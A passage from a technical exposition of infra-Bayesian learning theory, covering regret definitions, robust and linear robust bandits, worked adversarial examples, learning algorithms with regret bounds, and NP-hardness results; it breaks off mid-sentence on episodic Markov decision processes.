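Kosoy and Appel mainly added a theory of learning. Maxmin expected utility describes how to choose given one set of priors. Kosoy's 2017 paper showed that a forecaster can start from a list of partial hypotheses and learn whichever of them are true, but this forecaster observes without acting. The 2020 sequence extended the approach to agents whose actions affect what happens next, including in environments that contain predictors of the agent. It also gave an update rule and a definition of learnability. This extension made it possible to ask how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning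 which laws hold.

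## What does low infra-Bayesian regret guarantee when no hypothesis describes the world in full?

Infra-Bayesian regret compares a policy with the most an agent could guarantee itself if it knew which law held. For a law $\Lambda$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_{\Lambda,\gamma}(\pi')-V_{\Lambda,\gamma}(\pi) ,$$

where $V_{\Lambda,\gamma}$ is the worst-case value from before, now with a subscript for the discount factor. A class of laws is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret tends to 0 under every law in the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1. If every law describes a single environment completely, these are the ordinary definitions, so the Heaven or Hell class is unlearnable here too.

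Suppose that the policies $\pi_\gamma$ learn a class and that the true environment $\mu$ obeys one of its laws, $\Lambda$. This means that whatever policy the agent follows, the resulting distribution over histories belongs to the credal set that $\Lambda$ assigns to that policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi_\gamma}[R]\;\ge\; V_{\Lambda,\gamma}(\pi_\gamma)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}V_{\Lambda,\gamma}(\pi')-\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda) .$$

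The inequality holds because the lowest expected reward in a set is no higher than the expected reward under any member. As $\gamma$ tends to 1 the regret vanishes, so in the long run the agent earns at least the law's best worst-case value. The agent doesn't need to identify which laws are true. If several are, the bound holds for each, and the law with the highest value gives the strongest guarantee.

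Some useful hypothesis classes are learnable, such as robust bandits, where each hypothesis gives every action a credal set over outcomes and no choice has a lasting effect. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows that the strategy of Gelb's bird, which mostly plays the action with the best average so far, still works in this setting.

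Murphy knows this strategy and can try to mislead the agent. Suppose the true law guarantees an average reward of 0.4 on lever 2 but guarantees nothing about lever 1. Murphy could make lever 1 give a reward of 1 for the first 1,000 pulls and 0 afterwards. The agent would keep pulling lever 1 about 1,500 more times, until the lever's average fell to 0.4, and then switch to lever 2. By then the agent has averaged 0.4 per pull, which is all the law guaranteed, so Murphy gains nothing from the trick. Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy, which covers laws with finitely many states if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

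Gelb describes a case in which a law protects an agent from an opponent it can't model. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each have the answer yes with probability 1/2. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the bettor's replies, picks one question to ask. The bettor wins \$1.10 for a correct answer, loses \$1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he will be right, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round and accepts. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An agent whose law leaves Omega's choice open doesn't need a theory of how Omega chooses. It finds that every way of betting has a negative worst-case value, so it refuses.

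### How much realizability remains

The guarantee still depends on having a true law in the class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls this version of the realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic", since a law can be true without being complete. Taken literally, the assumption is trivial to satisfy, because every environment obeys the law under which anything can happen. But as in the meteor example, such a law usually guarantees nothing. The agent needs a true law with a high worst-case value.

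The guarantee also requires the law to be exactly true. If the law is that a lever pays at least 0.4 on average, and the true average is 0.39, the guarantee no longer applies. An agent that also considers a minimum of 0.38 loses very little when this happens, so designers can make a class tolerant of small errors by including looser versions of each law. Looser versions don't help if none of the laws captures the regularities that matter for reward.

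### Comparison with agnostic regret

Learning theorists already had a way to do without realizability. In the agnostic setting, they assume nothing about the data and compare the learner with the best member of some class. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) does this for a learner that predicts labels one at a time. The natural measure is the number of mistakes if some hypothesis fits every label, and otherwise regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis. The proof takes the longest part of the sequence that a single hypothesis fits perfectly and applies the realizable-case mistake bound to it. The resulting regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average number of excess mistakes per round tends to zero on any sequence.

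This is a strong result about prediction, but a similar result is harder to get for an agent that acts. After each round, a predictor can check how every hypothesis would have done, because its prediction didn't affect the label. An agent that pulls one lever doesn't see what reward the others would have given, and its earlier actions may have changed the rewards they give now. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions work by Zanette and colleagues as one of the few results on non-realizable reinforcement learning.

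Kosoy instead keeps a form of realizability that doesn't require a complete description of the world. She compared three versions of a bandit with a lever for every number between 0 and 1, where each lever has a fixed payout.

In the realizable version, the payouts follow a polynomial of degree at most $d$, so the learner can pull $d+1$ levers, work out the whole curve and then pull the lever at its peak. In the agnostic version, the curve can have any shape, and the learner must still find the best lever. No learner can guarantee this, because it can't infer anything about one lever from the payout of another, and the best lever may be a single point that it never tries.

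In Kosoy's version, each hypothesis is only that the curve lies on or above a certain polynomial of degree at most $d$. The learner has to do as well as the highest peak among the correct lower bounds. Suppose every lever $x$ gives a reward of at least $0.8x$ and one isolated lever gives 0.95. If $0.8x$ has the highest peak of the correct bounds, the learner has to reach 0.8 but may miss the lever that gives 0.95.

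Kosoy suggested that the learner should take the most optimistic lower bound that fits the payouts so far and pull the lever where that bound is highest. If the payout is at least as high as the bound, the learner is doing well enough. If it's lower, the learner discards that bound and moves on to the next. Kosoy expected this to converge quickly for low degrees, though she hadn't derived a rate.

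Infra-Bayesianism changes the benchmark in the agnostic problem. The learner competes with the highest reward that any true hypothesis in its class guarantees, rather than with the best lever. How much weaker this benchmark is depends on the class. Suppose one lever of an ordinary bandit pays 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps. The agnostic benchmark for that lever is its average reward, 0.5. A hypothesis that sets the same lower bound for every step can guarantee only 0, while one that sets a lower bound for each pair of steps can guarantee the full average of 0.5. A designer who wants the stronger benchmark therefore has to include hypotheses that can express it.

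Other models also let an adversary choose from a restricted set of distributions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) discusses smoothed online learning, where this restriction makes learning from an adversary's data as easy as learning from a fixed random source. In smoothed online learning the learner knows the set in advance, whereas in a robust bandit it has to learn the set.

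Using credal sets is not enough by itself to solve the problem. The learning theorist Pathak suggested keeping ordinary regret and being Knightian about the prior. A policy would then need a low value of

$$\max_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim P}\,[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu)] ,$$

where $C$ is a credal set of priors over environments. If $C$ contains a single prior, this is Bayesian regret, and if it contains all of them, it is the regret in the worst environment in the class. Kosoy objected that the proposal doesn't address non-realizability at all, and Pathak agreed. Every environment in the formula belongs to the class, so a policy can score well and still do anything whatever outside it. In Kosoy's definition, the credal set is inside each hypothesis, and one hypothesis can therefore cover environments too complicated for the agent to describe.

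### What a partial law can rule out

The earlier policy, which plays the worthless action Y for as long as the bits alternate, has low regret in every ordinary bandit. But if we add a law that places no constraint on the bits, Murphy can send 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The policy then earns 0, while an agent that always plays X is guaranteed 1. The policy's regret is therefore 1, and no family of such policies can learn the class. The same law rules out policies with any other trigger sequence, including sequences nobody has thought of.

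Matolcsi makes the problem harder by letting the bits affect the reward. The full reward for a step is 11 points. The agent loses 10 points whenever the bit is 1, and 1 point whenever it plays Y. The bits don't depend on its actions, so it should always play X.

Leaving the bits open is no longer enough. If they alternate and the agent responds by playing Y, it loses an average of 5 points a step to the bits and 1 to its own action. But the open law also allows Murphy to send only 1s, and the agent would then lose 10 points a step even if it played X. Murphy therefore would not choose to alternate the bits, since that hurts the agent less. The policy's worst case is then essentially as good as that of always playing X, and its regret tends to zero. Matolcsi shows that the same holds for every law that only confines the probability of a 1 to a fixed range that does not depend on the agent's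 actions.

A law with a few internal states can describe the alternating bits exactly, so the next example uses the square-free sequence, which has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1. A policy that learns the ordinary finite-state models can still fail on this sequence. The share of 1s is $6/\pi^2\approx 0.608$. An agent that plays X loses 6.08 points per step on average, and one that plays Y loses 7.08.

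Matolcsi considers a law that requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest open. The open positions are $\tfrac34\times\tfrac89=\tfrac23$ of the total, so Murphy can take at most 6.67 points a step from an agent that always plays X. If the agent has the bad response, Murphy can take 7.08 by sending the square-free sequence. This agent's regret under the law is 0.41 points a step, or about 0.04 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and it doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. A policy that learns a class containing this law can't have that failure, even though the law doesn't constrain two thirds of the bits.

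The same calculation for other laws shows how much detail is necessary.

| Positions where the law requires a 0 | Worst loss per step if the agent always plays X | Regret per step of the policy that plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| multiples of 4 | 7.50 | 0 |
| multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 0.41 |
| multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 6.40 | 0.68 |

A law that mentions only the multiples of 4 is true and informative, but it doesn't exclude the failure. A law can exclude it only if the gap between the worst loss the law allows and the actual loss from the bits, 6.08 points, is smaller than the 1 point the agent wastes by playing Y. A law that covers the multiples of 4 and 9 has a gap of 0.59. If playing Y wasted only 0.5 points, the law would also have to cover the multiples of 25, and if it wasted only 0.3, the multiples of 49 too. A law about 4 and 9 needs a counter that runs to 36, while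 one that also covers 25 and 49 needs a counter that runs to 44,100. Excluding smaller kinds of waste can therefore take much more complicated laws.

According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a hypothesis class small enough for the agent to handle might still come close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet. He considers this direction promising but doesn't know how to make "likely to meet" precise.

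### Unexplained good luck

In these examples, the agent can act wastefully without extra regret when things go better for it than its true laws can explain. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It has no useful law about anything else, so it plans for the worst there. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, and these are worth more to it than an unburnt hand. Murphy would never allow that much good luck just to trick the agent into touching the stove, so a policy that touches the stove on such days has no extra regret. Matolcsi admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if some law accounts for most of the good luck.

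One proposed remedy is a family of laws, one for each of many values of $c$, under which the stove always burns and the average loss from everything else is at most $c$. But it is unclear over what period the agent should take the average. If a law requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 steps, for example, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will violate it, and the same is true for any other fixed window.

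Averaging over the agent's whole discounted lifetime instead would require the law to refer to $\gamma$. Matolcsi shows why the theory can't allow such laws. Under one of them, the stove burns the agent $\tfrac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$ times and then turns things to gold. To test this law, the agent must keep touching the stove through steps that carry about 39% of its total discounted value, and this share doesn't fall as $\gamma$ tends to 1. With a fixed number of burns, such as 10,000, the share would become negligible.

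Matolcsi sees no third way to write such a law. Capping the running average from some fixed step onwards would need neither a window nor $\gamma$, but the cap could be too loose. If each run is twice as long as the last, the running share of bad observations swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The cap would have to be about 2/3, although the discounted share stays close to 1/2, and the agent could still waste the difference between the two. Such a law also needs an unlimited counter, so Kosoy's theorem about finite-state laws doesn't cover it.

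Kosoy first replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, checking hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good. Any agent that learns has to do this. She compared it to early chemists, who may have looked foolish while playing with substances that later gave us fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent has finished exploring. It has burnt its hand many times, which would normally be enough to guarantee that it will stay away, and he found it odd that a change in the weather could remove that guarantee.

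Kosoy accepted that a regret bound doesn't rule this out, but she doubted that a natural algorithm would behave this way. Her example was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which repeatedly picks a hypothesis that is plausible on the evidence and follows its best policy. UCB would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, at least if it chose sensibly among policies with the same worst-case value. Many policies can tie because they differ only in what they do after lucky events that Murphy would never allow.

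### Can a stronger requirement help?

Kosoy tried to turn this into a formal requirement. She called a policy robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. Noise sometimes produces unexpected luck, so an optimal policy must respond well to it. She first proposed that the agent should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law. She soon withdrew this proposal because several laws can be true at once. If one of them is a more specific version of another, generally no policy is optimal for both.

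She then considered requiring convergence to a robustly optimal policy for some more specific version of each true law. She tested this with an agent that sees either $p$, which carries no loss, or $q$, which carries a loss of 1. The agent can play $a$ with no loss or $b$ with a loss of 0.1. If it knows nothing about what determines the observations, Murphy always shows $q$, and always playing $a$ is optimal. Playing $b$ right after seeing $p$, and $a$ the rest of the time, is also optimal, because if Murphy showed $p$ to trigger $b$, the agent would avoid a loss of 1 and incur only 0.1.

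With noise, the two policies perform differently, because $p$ occasionally appears and playing $b$ loses 0.1. However, under some more specific laws, playing $b$ leads to $p$ instead of $q$. The second policy is robustly optimal for some of these laws, so the requirement still permits that policy.

It would exclude the second policy if the agent knew that the observations don't depend on its actions. To express this in an infra-POMDP, Kosoy would have to hide part of the state from Murphy, and she wasn't sure whether any algorithm could then meet her requirement. She guessed that one could if the agent could randomise in a way that Murphy can never observe. But such randomisation would destroy, or at least complicate, the theory's treatment of predictors, which is one of its main attractions.

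Kosoy tentatively concluded from this that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes. With a rich enough prior, there is always some possible way that touching it does good, so the agent can never learn for certain that the stove only burns. An agent with a perfect model of its environment could stop exploring, but it would also never be pleasantly surprised. This answers the charge that exploration is irrational, but it doesn't resolve Matolcsi's narrower complaint, because low regret limits how much reward the agent loses overall without ensuring that it keeps acting on a particular fact it has learned.

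### Does a good prior solve the problem?

Another way to exclude foolish policies is to require optimality under a prior over laws, which is stricter than low regret. Matolcsi shows that this can also fail. He first considers an ordinary Bayesian agent that, as before, loses 10 points for a 1 and 1 point for playing Y. The bits don't depend on its actions, but the agent isn't certain of this. It notices that the bits spell out a promise in Morse code that if it plays Y until step 1,000, it will get 1,000 steps of 0s. The agent complies but doesn't get the promised 0s. The bits then spell out an apology and the same offer for step 10,000, and so on.

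Suppose the agent's prior gives a fair amount of weight to hypotheses in which such a promise is true, and very little to any other explanation of the message. After a few repetitions, it might give the promise a probability of 1/2. In Matolcsi's rough calculation, an agent at step $t$ gives up 1 point now for an even chance of saving 10 points at about step $10t$. This looks worthwhile as long as $5\gamma^{9t}>1$, or until about step $0.18/(1-\gamma)$. The agent wastes a point at every step until then, so a longer horizon doesn't make the loss negligible.

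Each promise concerns a limited period, so none of the hypotheses contains a trap, and the class is learnable. The failure occurs because the class doesn't include the environment that keeps making false promises.

An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same trick if its only laws about Morse code also require Murphy to keep his promises. It reasons that if Murphy were free to choose the bits, he would have sent all 1s instead of wasting 0s on a message, so it takes the message as strong evidence that he must keep his promise. A law that requires the message but lets Murphy break the promise would give the agent another explanation, as long as the prior gave that law enough weight.

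Matolcsi thinks a prior favouring simple laws might avoid the problem, but might also do so for ordinary Bayesian agents. As evidence, he cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. If every even bit is 0, a suitably normalised predictor with this prior learns to predict those bits with near certainty, whatever the odd bits are. He conjectures that its predictions always converge to 80% if the even bits are instead 0 at random 80% of the time, but reports that this is an open question. So the advantage of infra-Bayesianism here may be that a law about the even bits alone makes such facts easy to prove.

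The Solomonoff prior cannot be computed, so it is unclear whether any practical class of laws is rich enough. Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on the classical theory but probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed laws. He doubts that theorists can say much about which classes are realistic for an agent smaller than its environment.

Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She says that a Solomonoff prior with limits on computation almost works, and is intractable only for complicated reasons related to P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. She also notes that deep learning performs well across many domains using simple algorithms, and thinks this probably has a mathematical explanation in the form of such a prior. She suggests that agents could also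 represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, and so consider more of them than they could simulate.

The success of deep learning is some evidence that rich and tractable priors exist. It is weaker evidence that they would contain the right laws, because a law can be true and still constrain too little to help, like the law about every fourth bit in the square-free example.

A suitable class is also of little use if the agent learns it too slowly. Kosoy has pointed out that if speed doesn't matter, it's easy to build a learner from Exp3, a bandit algorithm for payouts that an adversary controls. The learner treats each policy as a lever to try. But she thinks this blind trial and error misses the point, because the agent doesn't use the regularities that its laws describe.

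## Which infra-Bayesian regret bounds have been proved?

Exp3's regret after $T$ rounds is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of levers. An agent that chooses between two actions after each of 1,000 possible histories has $2^{1000}$ policies, so a bound that treats every policy as a lever is valid but too large to be useful. A better bound depends on the number of parameters in a hypothesis instead of the number of policies.

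Theorists usually state these bounds for $T$ rounds without discounting. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis. The regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr].$$

If $R_T$ grows as $\sqrt T$ or $T^{2/3}$, the average regret per round tends to zero. The notation $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ means at most of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

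### Linear robust bandits

Suppose an arm is a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and each pull produces an outcome $(u,s)$ in a disc of radius 1. The agent sees $u$ and $s$ and earns $(1+s)/2$. It doesn't know that the mean of $u$ is always $0.6x$. Murphy can choose $s$ freely, as long as the outcome stays in the disc.

This rule doesn't include $s$, but it still limits the reward. If the agent pulls $x=0$, the mean of $u$ is 0, and Murphy can set $s=-1$ for a reward of 0. If it pulls $x=1$, the mean of $u$ is 0.6, so the mean of $s$ can't be below $-0.8$ and the expected reward is at least 0.1. The arm $x=-1$ guarantees the same, so $V^*=0.1$.

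This is a small example of a linear robust bandit. Arms and outcomes are vectors, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a list of linear equations that the mean outcome must satisfy.

Kosoy proved regret bounds for such bandits in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and published a shorter version as a journal article in 2025. Her algorithm, IUCB, extends the optimistic UCB rule to credal sets. Its regret is

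$$\tilde O\Bigl(Z^2\bigl(\tfrac{1}{\text{sine}}+1\bigr)R\sqrt{WT}\Bigr),$$

where $Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $W$ is the number of equations and $R$ is a kind of condition number. The numbers of arms and outcomes don't appear. If a fixed gap separates the best arms from the rest, the regret grows only as $\log T$. Without such a gap, no learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have a lower bound of that order.

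The "sine" measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations cross the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. It matters because the agent has to estimate the equations from noisy data. In the disc example, if the agent estimates the slope as 0.59 when it is really 0.6, its estimate of the guaranteed reward at $x=1$ is wrong by only 0.004. But if the true slope is 1, the line $u=1$ touches the disc at a single point, so Murphy can only choose $s=0$ and the reward is 0.5. An agent that estimates the slope as 0.99 calculates that Murphy can push $s$ down to $-0.14$, so the same error of 0.01 makes its estimate of the guaranteed reward wrong by 0.07.

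The transversality condition excludes hypotheses that come too close to this case. Let $D$ be the set of possible outcomes, and let $K(x)$ be the set of points in $D$ that satisfy the equations for arm $x$. For some constant $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, every point $p$ that satisfies the equations but lies outside $D$ must obey

$$\mathrm{dist}(p,D)\;\ge\;\sigma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,K(x)).$$

For a line that crosses the disc, the largest possible $\sigma$ is half the length of the segment inside the disc. This is 0.8 for the line $u=0.6$ and 0.14 for $u=0.99$. No positive $\sigma$ works for $u=1$. Regret bounds grow with $1/\sigma$, so they become weaker as the line approaches the edge.

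### The ellipsoid algorithm

Kosoy and Pathak begin *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* with a simple learner for the case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. The learner combines an arm $x$ and an outcome $y$ into one vector, $w=(1,x,y)$. A mean outcome $y$ satisfies the true equations for arm $x$ exactly when $w$ lies in a certain linear subspace $\mathcal L$. In the disc example, the vectors are $(1,x,u,s)$, and $\mathcal L$ contains those whose third entry is 0.6 times the second.

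If the learner could see exact means, it could collect the vectors and take the subspace they span. Since it sees only noisy averages, it keeps an ellipsoid

$$E_V=\{w : w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le 1\},$$

which is long in the directions where it has observed means and thin in the others. Initially, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the length of a block of rounds. In each block, the learner does the following:

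1. For each arm $x$, find the outcomes $y$ in $D$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid. These are the means that the learner currently treats as feasible.
2. If some arm has no feasible means, choose such an arm. Otherwise, find the lowest reward over each arm's feasible means, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
3. Pull the chosen arm $n$ times and compute the average outcome $\bar y$.
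4. If $\bar w=(1,x,\bar y)$ lies outside the ellipsoid, replace $V$ with $V+\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$, which stretches the ellipsoid enough to include $\bar w$. Otherwise, leave $V$ unchanged.

Suppose the disc example has no noise and Murphy always chooses the lowest $s$ he can. At first no arm has feasible means, so the learner can choose any arm, say $x=0$. It observes $(0,-1)$ and earns 0. The other arms still have no feasible means, so it might try $x=1$ next. It observes $(0.6,-0.8)$ and earns 0.1 per round. Now only the negative arms have no feasible means. The learner tries $x=-1$ and observes $(-0.6,-0.8)$.

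After these three blocks, every arm has feasible means. The lowest reward is 0 for $x=0$, about 0.02 for $x=0.5$, and 0.1 for $x=1$ and $x=-1$, so the learner settles on one of the two best arms. Murphy has never shown how high $s$ can go, but the learner doesn't need this information. If Murphy later chooses a higher $s$, the learner may have to update again, but it will be earning more than $V^*$.

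The learner chooses an arm optimistically even though it uses the worst case. The ellipsoid grows only to include averages that the learner has observed, so the learner tends to treat too few means as feasible. Its estimate of an arm's worst case is therefore either roughly right or too high. If it is too high, the learner pulls the arm and either gets the reward it expected or learns something new.

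### Why the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$

The proof rests on three facts:

- The average of $n$ outcomes differs from the average of their true means by about $1/\sqrt n$. Every point of the ellipsoid therefore lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of $\mathcal L$, apart from logarithmic factors.
- If $(1,x,y)$ lies at distance $d$ from $\mathcal L$, the reward is at least the true worst case for $x$ minus $Gd$. The constant $G$ is proportional to $1+1/\sigma$, and this is where the proof needs transversality.
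- Each update more than doubles the determinant of $V$. The vectors $\bar w$ have bounded length, so the determinant can't keep doubling for long. If the vectors have $q$ entries, there are at most about $q(4+2\log_2 n)$ updates.

If a block doesn't lead to an update, its average outcome was among the means the learner treated as feasible, so its average reward was at least the chosen arm's estimated worst case. That estimate was the highest of any arm, and by the first two facts it was at least $V^*$ minus about $1/\sqrt n$. The block's regret over $n$ rounds is therefore at most about $\sqrt n$. There are at most $T/n$ such blocks, so their total regret is at most about $T/\sqrt n$.

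A block that leads to an update can lose as much as $n$, but only about $\log n$ blocks do so. The total regret is therefore at most of order

$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Ignoring the logarithm, the terms are equal when $n=T^{2/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$.

The constants are large. After a billion rounds in the disc example, the explicit bound from the proof allows an average regret above 1, which is more than the range of the reward. After a trillion rounds, it allows about 0.15. The learner may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

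### An efficient learner with $\sqrt T$ regret

The simple learner always completes a block, even when the first few outcomes already show that its estimates are wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner can stop early. It scores each arm by

$$\min_{y\in D}\bigl[r(x,y)+\lambda\,w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\bigr],$$

where $w=(1,x,y)$. The penalty is large for outcomes that conflict with what the learner has seen, so these outcomes affect the score less. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average after every pull. It ends the block and updates $V$ as soon as $n\,\bar w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}\bar w$ reaches 1, where $n$ is now the number of pulls in the block so far.

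Each block then has regret of about $\lambda$, plus about $1/\lambda$ per round. There are about $\log T$ blocks, so the total is about $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$. With $\lambda=\sqrt T$, this is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The researchers report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, working from their accumulated notes.

In the disc example, the explicit $\sqrt T$ bound is weaker than the simple learner's bound until around $10^{14}$ rounds. After a trillion rounds, it limits average regret to 0.27, compared with 0.15 for the simple learner.

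Kosoy and Pathak also prove that the second learner runs in time polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem's description. The learner's regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ times a polynomial in the dimensions, $1/\sigma$ and the range of the reward. Choosing an arm is the difficult step, because the learner must maximise a score that is itself a minimum. They use duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single non-convex quadratic optimisation problem. Because this problem has a small, fixed number of constraints, an existing algorithm can solve it efficiently.

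### Small changes make the problem NP-hard

In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy suggested that no efficient algorithm was known for these bandits probably because nobody had worked one out yet. One has since been found for the case where the sets of arms and outcomes are balls, but Kosoy and Pathak show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

In one of these, which encodes a graph, the arms fill a cube instead of a ball. Each arm has a coordinate $x_i$ between $-1$ and 1 for every vertex $i$. For every edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, the outcome has a coordinate whose mean must be a small fixed multiple of $x_i-x_j$. The reward is one further outcome coordinate, $s$.

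As in the disc example, the agent does best by making the constrained coordinates as large as possible, since that leaves Murphy less room to lower $s$. This means setting every $x_i$ to 1 or $-1$ so that as many edges as possible connect opposite signs. Choosing these signs is MAX-CUT, an NP-complete problem. If the arms filled a ball, the agent would only need the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which is easy to compute.

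This argument shows that finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Learning is hard too, because anyone who knows the hypothesis could simulate a learner, supply Murphy's responses and pick one of the learner's arms at random. If the learner's regret grows as $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, a long enough simulation probably gives a nearly optimal arm. An efficient learner would therefore give an efficient method for MAX-CUT, and randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

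The problem is also hard if the arms fill a ball and the outcomes form a simplex. This case matters because the distributions over any finite set of outcomes form a simplex. The problem is hard, too, if the equations can contain products of the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome, as Kosoy's thesis allows. It is easy if the arms form a simplex and the outcomes fill a ball, because the agent can run Exp3 on the simplex's corners.

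Learning can be hard even with an efficient planner. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a hidden set $U$ of $k$ vertices, and each arm is also a set of $k$ vertices. An agent that knows $U$ plays $U$. But Murphy can respond to every arm by showing the edges of the same graph. These responses are consistent with every $U$ whose vertices are all joined to each other in that graph. An agent with low regret would have to find such a set, which is the NP-complete problem CLIQUE.

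### Which classes have a bound at all?

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy address this question for robust bandits in general, not only linear ones. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. This coefficient measures how much an agent may have to lose in a round without learning anything useful.

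Let $\overline M$ be the agent's current estimate of how the environment responds, and let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$. Apart from one refinement, the coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{M}\;\Bigl\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[f^{\overline M}(a)\bigr]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[D^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}.$$

The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over actions. Some hypotheses predict almost the same observations as $\overline M$ for those actions, so trying the actions won't distinguish them from $\overline M$. The maximum is the largest gap, among these hypotheses, between the reward available under the hypothesis and the reward the agent expects to earn. The agent chooses $p$ to minimize this gap. In the refined version, a hypothesis slightly beyond the cutoff still counts, but with less weight. A hypothesis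 at twice the permitted squared distance gets half weight.

The distance $D$ is asymmetric because hypotheses are sets. For two credal sets $\Psi$ and $\Phi$, $D(\Psi\to\Phi)$ is the largest distance from any distribution in $\Psi$ to the nearest one in $\Phi$. For example, an estimate that an arm pays out with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 is at distance zero from a hypothesis that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.8, but an estimate of 0.4 to 0.8 is at a positive distance from a hypothesis of 0.5 to 0.6.

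The theorem bounds the regret by

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the largest value of the refined coefficient over all estimates $\overline M$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the quality of the estimates. With a failure probability of $\delta$ for each limit, the total squared error relative to the true hypothesis stays below $\beta$, and the total overestimate of reward stays below $\alpha$.

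An estimate can have zero error and still be too high. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7. If the arm actually gives 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its error is zero, but the agent receives 0.1 less than predicted every time.

Appel and Kosoy control both errors with a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper, plus a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market's reward estimate is too high. For a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, this gives $\beta=\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ and an $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt T$. With a million hypotheses and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is only about 21.

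If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors and the estimation term. If it shrinks only as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound is $T^{3/4}$ but the lower bound is only about $\sqrt T$, so the true rate could be anywhere between them. Provided that a good estimator exists, the bounds show that a class is learnable at a rate of $T^p$ for some $p<1$ exactly when its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$.

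For linear robust bandits with finitely many actions and observations, this theory replaces the factor $Z^2$ in Kosoy's bound with $Z$, which makes the bound 20 times smaller for a 20-dimensional hypothesis space. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient because it has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole hypothesis class in every round.

Kosoy studied a version of the idea for pure prediction in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. In related work by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for every question, and the learner tries to guess one of them. Kosoy and Pathak explain that the learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but doesn't know which acceptable label the adversary will choose.

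### Episodes with several steps

The bandit results don't involve states, but Appel and Kosoy's theory also covers robust Markov decision processes played in episodes. They treat the policy for an episode as a single action and everything that happens in the episode as a single observation. Each episode starts from the same initial state.

The tiger model from earlier could have 20-year episodes. If the tigers die out in year 3, the group loses 17 years of reward, but the next episode starts with a living population.

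With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the regret is

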